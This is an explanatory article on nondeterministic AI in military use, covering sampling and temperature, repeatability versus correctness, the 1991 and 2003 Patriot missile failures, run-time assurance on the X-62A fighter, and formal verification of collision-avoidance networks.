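# Military and defence uses of nondeterministic AI: verification, reproducibility and the limits of human oversight

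## What nondeterminism is and why it matters to armed forces

A computer system is nondeterministic when the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Many of the AI models that armed forces have adopted behave this way. Militaries use AI to recognise targets in imagery, support commanders' decisions, draft plans, and steer vehicles and weapons.

Suppose a staff officer is planning the defence of a river crossing. The officer gives a language model (a program that writes text by predicting one piece at a time) the division's order, a description of the terrain and the latest intelligence, and asks for a course of action, the military term for one possible way to carry out a mission. The first answer is to hold the near bank and keep a tank company in reserve. The officer closes the window without saving, pastes in the same material and asks again. The second answer is to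 give up the bank and counterattack while the enemy is half across. Both answers read well, and the situation has not changed. If the commander had already acted on the first answer, it might be impossible to reproduce the advice behind that decision.

In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025), two researchers at Tampere University in Finland, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents would benefit from summarising. It listed documents such as field manuals, intelligence briefings and policy documents. When they repeated the conversation on another day, Copilot added after-action reviews, field exercises and virtual-reality simulations. They saw no apparent reason for the change, though the wording of the conversation may have differed or Microsoft may have changed the product in between. They called the lack of consistency a major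 concern for any military application. A longer list of documents is harmless, but in simulated crises, experimenters have seen recommended courses of action that share little from one run to the next.

### Five sources of variation

The best-known cause is deliberate. A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Software called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random, so that likelier tokens come up more often. It adds that token to the text and the process starts again. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If token *i* has logit $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

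$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has written "The brigade should" and only three next words are possible: "defend" with a logit of 1.79, "withdraw" with 1.10 and "attack" with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Temperature | "defend" | "withdraw" | "attack" | Chance that two runs pick different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
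| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 35% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 54% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 63% |

The logits are the same in every row (the percentages are rounded). Lowering the temperature increases the highest-scoring token's share of the probability, and raising it makes the shares more even. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so at that setting software always picks the highest-scoring token. One different word can change the rest of the output, because every later token depends on the text so far. For example, a run that has written "withdraw" will go on to plan a withdrawal.

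A random draw can still be repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, explains that the draw normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose starting value, or seed, fixes its entire sequence. If the generator produces 0.72, the decoder chooses "withdraw", which is assigned the range from 0.60 to 0.90, and it will make the same choice whenever the seed and the probabilities are the same. Sampling is therefore the easiest cause of variation to switch off or record.

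The probabilities can shift too. Computers round their arithmetic, so results can vary slightly with how a busy server groups and orders its calculations. These small differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, even at temperature zero.

Rewording a prompt can also change a model's output, which specialists call prompt sensitivity. This differs from nondeterminism because the input has changed. "Propose a defence of the crossing" and "How should we defend the crossing?" mean the same to a reader, but the model receives different tokens and may produce a different plan. Image recognisers have a similar problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns of "practical irreproducibility", in which very small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs and testers may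 be unable to recreate an input exactly. For example, a drone that flies the same route twice will not record identical pixels.

Variation also comes from the systems and data connected to the model. In June 2026 the US Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, a capability in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Such agents fetch documents, query databases and may keep notes from earlier sessions. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent with a memory is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change to it. Some of this variation is desirable, since a new report of enemy armour across a river, for example, should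 change the agent's answer.

Finally, the supplier may replace the model itself. In *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat* (2025), Levinson, a US Space Force officer and former software executive, asks how an operator would know whether a new version is still as accurate as the old one. He recommends that one person in each team keep 20 to 50 test cases for each use and rerun them periodically and after any change to the model or the prompts. In its manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense tells testers to expect that several training runs on the same data may yield different models, so retraining on the old data may not restore the old model.

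Strictly speaking, only sampling and numerical differences are nondeterminism. In the other cases, either the input or the configuration has changed. The configuration is everything apart from the input that determines the system's behaviour: weights (the numbers a model learns in training), software, hardware, settings and connected data. An investigator with good enough records can tell these cases apart, but the officer using the system cannot.

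### Repeatable, predictable and correct

A system is repeatable if it gives the same output from the same recorded input and configuration. It is predictable if someone can say beforehand, within stated bounds, what it will do in a given situation. It is correct if its output is right, for example if the vehicle it identifies as a tank is a tank, or the bridge it assesses as strong enough will bear the load. People often confuse these properties, but none of them guarantees another.

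Repeatable output can still be wrong. Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, three captains on the staff of a US Army brigade, described for the Modern War Institute at West Point how they used AI tools in a planning exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their colleagues caught errors that included fabricated names for control measures (the lines and areas that coordinate units on a map) and time-distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. On a tightly controlled machine at temperature zero, such a tool could give the same wrong arrival time on every run. An officer who reran it as a check would become more confident in the answer without learning whether it was correct.

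An AI system can also vary its wording without changing its recommendation. A logistics adviser might phrase its answer differently every time but always send the fuel convoy over the one bridge that can carry it. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in physics. An agent wrote 30 independent research plans from one input document, and the plans varied but overlapped substantially in their scientific decisions. This overlap is evidence that the agent was consistent, but not that it was correct, since all 30 plans could share a mistake.

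A system can be predictable without being repeatable, or the reverse. Artillery shells fired with the same settings land in different places, but gunners know how widely they scatter and plan for it. An image classifier may give the same photograph the same label every time, yet nobody can say which slightly different photograph will get a different label. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook that, for most machine learning, no theory exists to show where such abrupt changes will occur.

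Another article for the Modern War Institute argues that forces should rely on deterministic models rather than purely generative ones because deterministic models are more suitable when lives are at stake. A deterministic model would make testing and investigation easier, but its determinism is no evidence that its advice is better or worse. A deterministic model can also be "stochastic" in the sense used in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026), which applies the word to the statistical way models derive the most likely output from training data. The paper gives this process as the cause of errors that look nonsensical to people.

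Correctness is also harder to establish for some outputs than for others. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, distinguishes descriptions of the present from plans for the future. Someone can in principle check whether the object in the image was a tank. The officer at the river can't check the two plans this way, because they concern events that have not happened and the commander will carry out only one of them.

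### Verification and validation

Defence testers distinguish between verifying a system and validating it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), also known as DoD Instruction 5000.61, defines verification as determining that a model accurately represents "the developer's conceptual description and specifications". It defines validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. An official then accredits the model by certifying that it is acceptable for that use.

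Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A recogniser specified to find nine in ten tanks in clear summer photographs passes verification if it does so. It can still fail validation, with no fault in its code, if the army flies it over snow to look for tanks painted white.

The department wrote these definitions for simulations and has since applied them to AI, which they fit less well. In a simulation, a "model" represents something in the world, such as a missile's flight. In machine learning, it is a mathematical function whose parameters developers have fitted to data. It is unclear what it would mean for a recommended course of action to accurately represent the real world. Developers also use "validation data" to mean the examples on which they tune a model during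 training, so a vendor may call a model validated in that sense when nobody has tried it in anything like field conditions.

The instruction also requires testers to record which version they checked. This matters more for a commercial language model than for software that changes once a year, because evidence about the model can go out of date whenever the supplier updates it. The manual for operational testing leaves out generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

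### What repeatability is for

Repeatability matters even if correctness is the ultimate goal, because four kinds of work depend on it.

Testing before use is one of them. In regression testing, testers rerun inputs with known results after every change and look for differences. If outputs vary even without a change, a difference no longer shows that something broke. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including repeatable behaviour, all of which AI agents weaken. Variation also builds up when an agent works through a chain of steps, because each output becomes the next input. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, for instance by measuring how much behaviour varies between runs. That requires resampling, which means running the same input many times and counting how often each kind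 of output occurs.

Nondeterminism makes faults harder to find. If an error shows up in one run out of twenty, an engineer who changes the prompt and runs the case again has a 95% chance of not seeing the error, even if the change did nothing. Hydari and Iqbal note that with a fixed seed and frozen data, engineers can work out whether a change in behaviour came from the prompt, the surrounding software or the model version.

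After an incident, investigators want to replay the case from its records and get the original output again. They can do this, or come close, only if the system logged the full context, the results its tools returned and the decoding settings. Resampling, or running the model many times on the case, is a weaker substitute. It might show that the model recommends striking the wrong building in 3% of runs, but it cannot recover what led to the original recommendation.

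Nondeterminism also makes it harder to assign responsibility. A saved copy of the output is enough to prove what an officer saw, but blame often depends on what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the model would have recommended the same target if the intelligence file had been current or the officer had phrased the request more carefully. When nobody can rerun the case with one thing changed, the developer can blame the officer's wording, the officer can blame the model, and the commander can blame bad luck. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports a long-standing worry about a "responsibility gap", in which people and machines share a decision so thoroughly that it becomes unclear who is responsible for it.

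### Military uses and human roles

How much nondeterminism matters depends on the task. In target recognition, software picks out vehicles, buildings or people in sensor data. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to US commands, combines sensor feeds and flags threats. Such software usually makes no random draws once in service, so most of its unexpected outputs come from inputs that are never quite the same.

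Decision-support systems recommend or rank options for a human who formally decides, and planning tools also draft the plan. Thunderforge, a US programme that began in March 2025 with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, uses language models to draft operations plans and wargame them. In such tools, sampling, rewording and live data can all change the output at once. Staffs have so far kept the stakes low. The brigade at Fort Polk completed three full operations orders in about 23 hours each. AI extracted tasks from higher orders and formatted what the plans officer had said aloud, but the officers handled courses of action themselves. Chapa and Cantu (2025) found in *Human-Machine Planning* that students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model mostly in the early analysis of a mission, when they were still gathering ideas. At that stage, a different answer on a second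 try does little harm and may help.

Autonomous controllers trained by machine learning can fly aircraft, steer vehicles and run defensive weapons. They issue commands far faster than anyone could read them, so a person has no time to check each one before it takes effect.

People can control these systems in three ways. They may approve each action, as when an officer confirms every target. They may supervise the system, letting it act while keeping a veto. Or they may set limits in advance, such as an area, a time window and a class of target, and let the system work within them. US policy counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human input, even if a person supervises it.

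How predictable a system needs to be depends on the role of the person overseeing it. An officer who approves single actions can use a system whose outputs vary, provided there is enough time and information to judge whether each output is correct. A supervisor has to recognise abnormal behaviour quickly, which requires a fairly good idea of what normal behaviour looks like. Someone who sets limits in advance sees individual decisions only after they have taken effect, and so depends almost wholly on predictability.

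## The Patriot missile failures of 1991 and 2003: what investigators could reconstruct

The Patriot, an air-defence system that Raytheon builds for the US Army, lets its crew work in two of these roles. It fires only if an operator approves in semi-automatic mode, and fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. Its software is deterministic and follows rules that programmers wrote by hand, but it has still behaved in ways its users did not expect. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators explained the 1991 failure in almost complete numerical detail. They explained much of what happened in 2003 but lacked the evidence to explain the rest.

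### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud (a short-range ballistic missile) hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit guarding the air base there, never engaged it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

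When the radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be when the radar next looks. The computer then ignores everything outside the range gate, a zone around that predicted point. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the Scud passes outside it and the system has no target to fire at.

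The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the software multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers (its temporary stores for numbers) held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). Each tick of the clock therefore came out short by

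$$0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.0000000954 \text{ seconds}$$

Alpha Battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the total error was

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

GAO puts a Scud's speed at 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second. At that speed it covers 575 metres in 0.343 seconds. GAO's table gives a displacement of 687 metres for the same interval, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

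| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Displacement of the range gate (metres, from GAO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The discrepancy hardly matters, because the system loses a Scud once the range gate has shifted by half its size. That happens after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for about 100.

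This arithmetic leaves a puzzle, as Skeel pointed out. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both clock readings are short by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. Over a gap of one second the computer would be wrong by about a millionth of a second, during which a Scud moves less than two millimetres. The explanation is that programmers had already half-fixed the problem. While adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the clock reading. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they missed some of them. The computer was then subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. If the pulses came at true times $t_1$ and $t_2$ after the last restart, and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-20}$, the elapsed time came out as

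$$t_2 - t_1(1-\varepsilon) = (t_2 - t_1) + \varepsilon t_1$$

The last term keeps growing while the machine is on. It would have almost disappeared if the programmers had kept the old conversion everywhere.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, too short a time for the error to matter. Israeli crews, who kept theirs running and attached data recorders, noticed the error first. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received their data, which showed a 20% shift in the gate after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the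 clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The fault was repeatable and one multiplication would have predicted it, yet it took the crew by surprise. Repeatability helped only afterwards, when it made up for a serious lack of evidence. American commanders had declined to attach recorders to their Patriots for fear of causing a shutdown. Investigators did not need a recording, because the clock error depended only on the hours since restart, which they knew. GAO's staff read the tracking code, found the instructions that lost precision and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. Anyone who sets the clock to 100 hours will get the same error every time. By contrast, if a fault appeared in one run out of twenty, an engineer would need about 60 clean runs to be reasonably sure that a repair had worked.

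The diagnosis explains why the battery did not fire, but it does not establish whether firing would have saved the barracks. *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) cites a congressional panel's finding that Patriots brought down at most four of 47 Scuds in the 1991 war.

### The Tornado

The automatic mode that crews used against Scuds came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work in lower and more crowded airspace. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that when the Army first fielded the Patriot, it told crews not to use this mode. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on air defence for more than 35 years, had warned that the mode's rules were "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. After 1991 the Army came to rely on the mode anyway.

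The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence during the 2003 invasion of Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably destroyed every one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, and the board estimated that the system had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would be expected to produce two mistakes.

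In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol moving straight towards them on their screen, marked as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot, Kevin Main, and its navigator, David Williams.

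The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors. One was the rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which used criteria covering the many types in existence worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have. A descending Tornado met those criteria. The software had done what its specification required, so in the terms used earlier, it would have passed verification but failed validation.

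An IFF reply, encrypted or unencrypted, would have overruled the classification. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's computer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit and saw little of the wider air picture.

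The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites evidence that testers had already seen the Patriot confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the fault nor told trainees about it.

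### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that they left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person brought a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April the system falsely reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, in central Iraq, an error Hawley attributes to radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptors' own seekers found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

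Central Command gave a different account, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this account, a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley describes no such clear decision to fire. The disagreement is large for a system whose software was deterministic, and it bears directly on blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, whereas Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

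The agreement between the stations may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol proposes that neighbouring radars were creating false targets for each other. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If it picks up an echo of another radar's pulse, the timing is wrong, and an error of one microsecond moves the apparent target by 150 metres. If Postol is right, batteries that seemed to confirm one another's sightings may have been causing them. This remains a hypothesis, but false tracks were common. A television reporter quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) counted hundreds of them before and during the invasion, and found that crews had only malfunctioning mobile phones for checking them with other batteries.

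### What the human in the decision could add

In both cases, a person stood between the computer's classification and the launch. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification. The safeguard that commanders then added failed within two weeks, by Hawley's account because the officer who gave the order misunderstood what it would do. Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, which the Army had trained into its crews. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air.

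The Defense Science Board proposed giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* questions this remedy, arguing that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer, and puts more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon developed the system. The Tornado case supports that view, because the Patriot crew already had the authority to hold fire but had no evidence that the symbol was wrong. A loaded code or a working data link might have given them some.

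After White's death the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The Army later began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley writes that similar incidents still occur in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events depart from the script.

### What nobody could replay

People had written the Patriot's rules, so investigators could read them. The British inquiry could say which criteria the Tornado had met, and that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. Responsibility often depends on "what if" findings like this. A learned image recogniser has no such written criteria, although engineers who have kept the model and the image can rerun the model on an altered version of the image.

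Investigators could not reconstruct everything that had happened from the system's rules alone. They also needed the inputs, and in 2003 the input that mattered was the state of a battlefield, whereas at Dhahran it had been a single number. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, concedes in its public summary that "there is often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

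The radar conditions over Karbala depended on the positions of several mobile radars and an aircraft, and on the timing of each pulse to within microseconds. Nobody could recreate all of those conditions. Central Command's summary does not explain why operators mistook a plane for a missile.

The inquiry also could not establish with certainty why the Tornado's IFF failed. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started and found it working, but there was no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during the mission. Even with the wreckage and the flight recorder, the inquiry could only call a power failure the "most likely explanation". It found that the Patriot battery lacked the unencrypted codes, but could say only that the battery's poor connection to headquarters "might have contributed" to this.

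Investigators depended largely on later accounts to establish what the crews had perceived. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, and he accuses the Army board of hindsight bias for deciding that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Even a perfect recording of the screen would not have settled whether the evidence was sufficient, because anyone who watches it now knows that the track was false.

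## Learned flight control: verifying the limits around a system instead of the system itself

Unlike the Patriot, whose rules investigators could read, a flight controller trained in a simulator has no written rules. It is a neural network, a mathematical function whose weights were adjusted during training until the simulated aircraft flew well. Since 2022 the US Air Force has let such controllers fly a real fighter with people aboard. The Air Force's safeguards act on what the aircraft is doing or about to do, so they do not require anyone to understand the network.

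### Dogfights with a safety pilot aboard

The fighter is the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. In December 2022, developers from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, loaded their AI agents into it and flew it over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told Breaking Defense that the flights revealed no "major problems" but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

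*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the Air Force's account of the first dogfights between an AI agent and a human pilot. In 2023 the agent flew the X-62A against a human in an ordinary F-16. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

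Safety pilots in the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights. According to *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, from Calspan, one of the programme's contractors, the test software runs alongside the original flight-control computer, and the aircraft can automatically disengage the test software when it detects unsafe commands. The Air Force Research Laboratory says this "safety trip" system allowed a team to fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

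The clean record is weak evidence about the agents. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with one unchanged agent, an agent that needed rescuing on 13% of its flights would have had about a 5% chance of completing them all without help. The software kept changing, so the flights are even weaker evidence about any one version. A safety pilot also could not have intervened in time in every situation. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the two aircraft would have covered the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

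These early tests also omitted much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that VISTA did not yet use real-world sensors or face contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force has since begun testing with real-world sensors. In April 2026, in tests called HAVE HEAT, an agent steered the X-62A using live data from an infrared pod and made 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force did not disclose the tests until August.

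In July 2026, DARPA (2026) also announced flights of standard F-16s under AI control at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. An agent controls the jet through an add-on kit, and the pilot can take over with a switch. The agency wants to use these jets to develop agents for fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who was then managing the work, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

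### Why conventional certification says little about a network

To get aviation software approved, engineers traditionally write down requirements, trace each one to the code that fulfils it, and test until every branch of the program has run. For example, the requirement "sound an alarm below 1,000 feet" can be traced to one line of code, and tests at 900 and 1,100 feet cover both branches.

The code of a neural network multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces any negative sum with zero. The same few lines run whether or not the network has learned to avoid the ground. A handful of inputs could exercise every line and both sides of the only branch, achieving full code coverage without showing that the network is safe. The weights determine the network's behaviour, and nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight.

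Flight testing alone is not a practical way to verify the system. In commercial aviation, a failure is considered "extremely improbable" at a rate of one per billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Demonstrating that rate through flight testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, and a change to the weights would restart the count.

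Kohler calls the dogfighting AI "non-deterministic". A trained network with fixed weights and no random draws can be deterministic in the strict sense, but in the air it never gets the same input twice. The opponent turns half a second later than last time, the wind has shifted, and each command changes what the sensors pick up next. Knowing that the network is deterministic would therefore not help the safety pilot predict the aircraft's next move.

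### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance leaves the network unverified and puts a simple, verified system between it and the aircraft. In the arrangement Hobbs and colleagues describe, a primary controller, which may be a network or a person, proposes a command. A monitor reads the aircraft's state, such as its altitude, speed and attitude, and calculates whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits. If it could, the command passes through unaltered. Just before that stops being possible, the switching condition is met and the backup controller takes over, perhaps levelling the wings and pulling up. Some designs hand control back as soon as the aircraft is safe, and others wait for a further release condition.

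F-16s already carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, to protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. The instructor, watching from another jet, shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

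The monitor has to calculate the last moment at which the backup will still work, because waiting until the aircraft reaches a limit would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time.

Suppose that an aircraft must stay above 18,700 feet. It is descending at $v$ feet per second, the system takes $t_d$ seconds to react, and the backup then pulls up with a constant upward acceleration $a$. The aircraft loses $v t_d$ feet during the delay and another $v^2/2a$ feet before it stops descending. The lowest altitude at which the backup can still save it is

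$$H_{\text{switch}} = H_{\min} + v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the delay is one second and the pull-up is 3 g, 1 g supports the aircraft's weight and the remaining 2 g, or about 64 feet per second squared, stops the descent. An aircraft descending at 300 feet per second loses 300 feet during the delay and about 700 during the pull-up, so the monitor must switch by 19,700 feet. If the descent began at 21,000 feet, the aircraft reaches that altitude after 4.3 seconds.

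| Descent rate (feet per second) | Height lost in the delay (feet) | Height lost in the pull-up (feet) | Lowest altitude for switching (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 175 | 19,025 |
| 300 | 300 | 700 | 19,700 |
| 450 | 450 | 1,570 | 20,720 |
| 600 | 600 | 2,800 | 22,100 |

Doubling the descent rate quadruples the height that the pull-up needs. At 600 feet per second, an aircraft at 21,000 feet is well above the floor but can no longer pull up in time. If engineers assume a one-second delay and the system takes two seconds, an aircraft descending at 300 feet per second will drop 300 feet below the floor.

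The formula does not describe the network, so a team can retrain the controller without redoing the calculation, and the controller need not be deterministic. Hobbs and colleagues say a main advantage of run-time assurance is that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes. They add that it should increase confidence in a system but is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

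### The same idea in flight

The floor of 18,700 feet comes from real tests. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It writes the floor as a function of altitude $H$:

$$h = H - H_{\min}$$

The aircraft is within the limit while $h$ is zero or more. Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching abruptly between them. The backup's share is $\lambda = e^{-\beta h}$, where $h$ is now that smallest margin and $\beta$ is a constant that engineers choose. If $\beta$ were 0.001 per foot, for example, the backup would have 5% of the control at a margin of 3,000 feet, 50% at 700 feet and all of it at zero.

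In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot flew at the limits and tried to break them. The aircraft stayed above the floor, below a ceiling of 22,700 feet and out of forbidden airspace. It exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently, and near the floor Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, so flight tests are needed to show how well it carries over to the aircraft.

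A human pilot flew the aircraft in those tests. In an earlier simulation of the X-62A, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a similar safety system around a neural-network controller, and with some tuning it kept the simulated aircraft within its limits. In April 2026, in tests called HAVE HOLIDAYS, the Air Force put a third party's agent on the X-62A itself and tried out safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Kohler does not report how often the rules intervened.

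Run-time assurance makes a system predictable in a narrow but useful way. If the model, sensors and backup are good enough, engineers can say beforehand that the aircraft will stay above 18,700 feet, even though nobody can predict which way the agent will turn. An agent could stay above that floor and still lose every dogfight, because run-time assurance does not check whether its tactics are correct.

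### Proving things about the network itself

The alternative is to prove mathematically that a network can never give specified outputs. The best-known attempt concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit into three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

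Developers had tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between any two tested points. Their program looks for an input that would violate a stated property, and proves the property if it can show that no such input exists.

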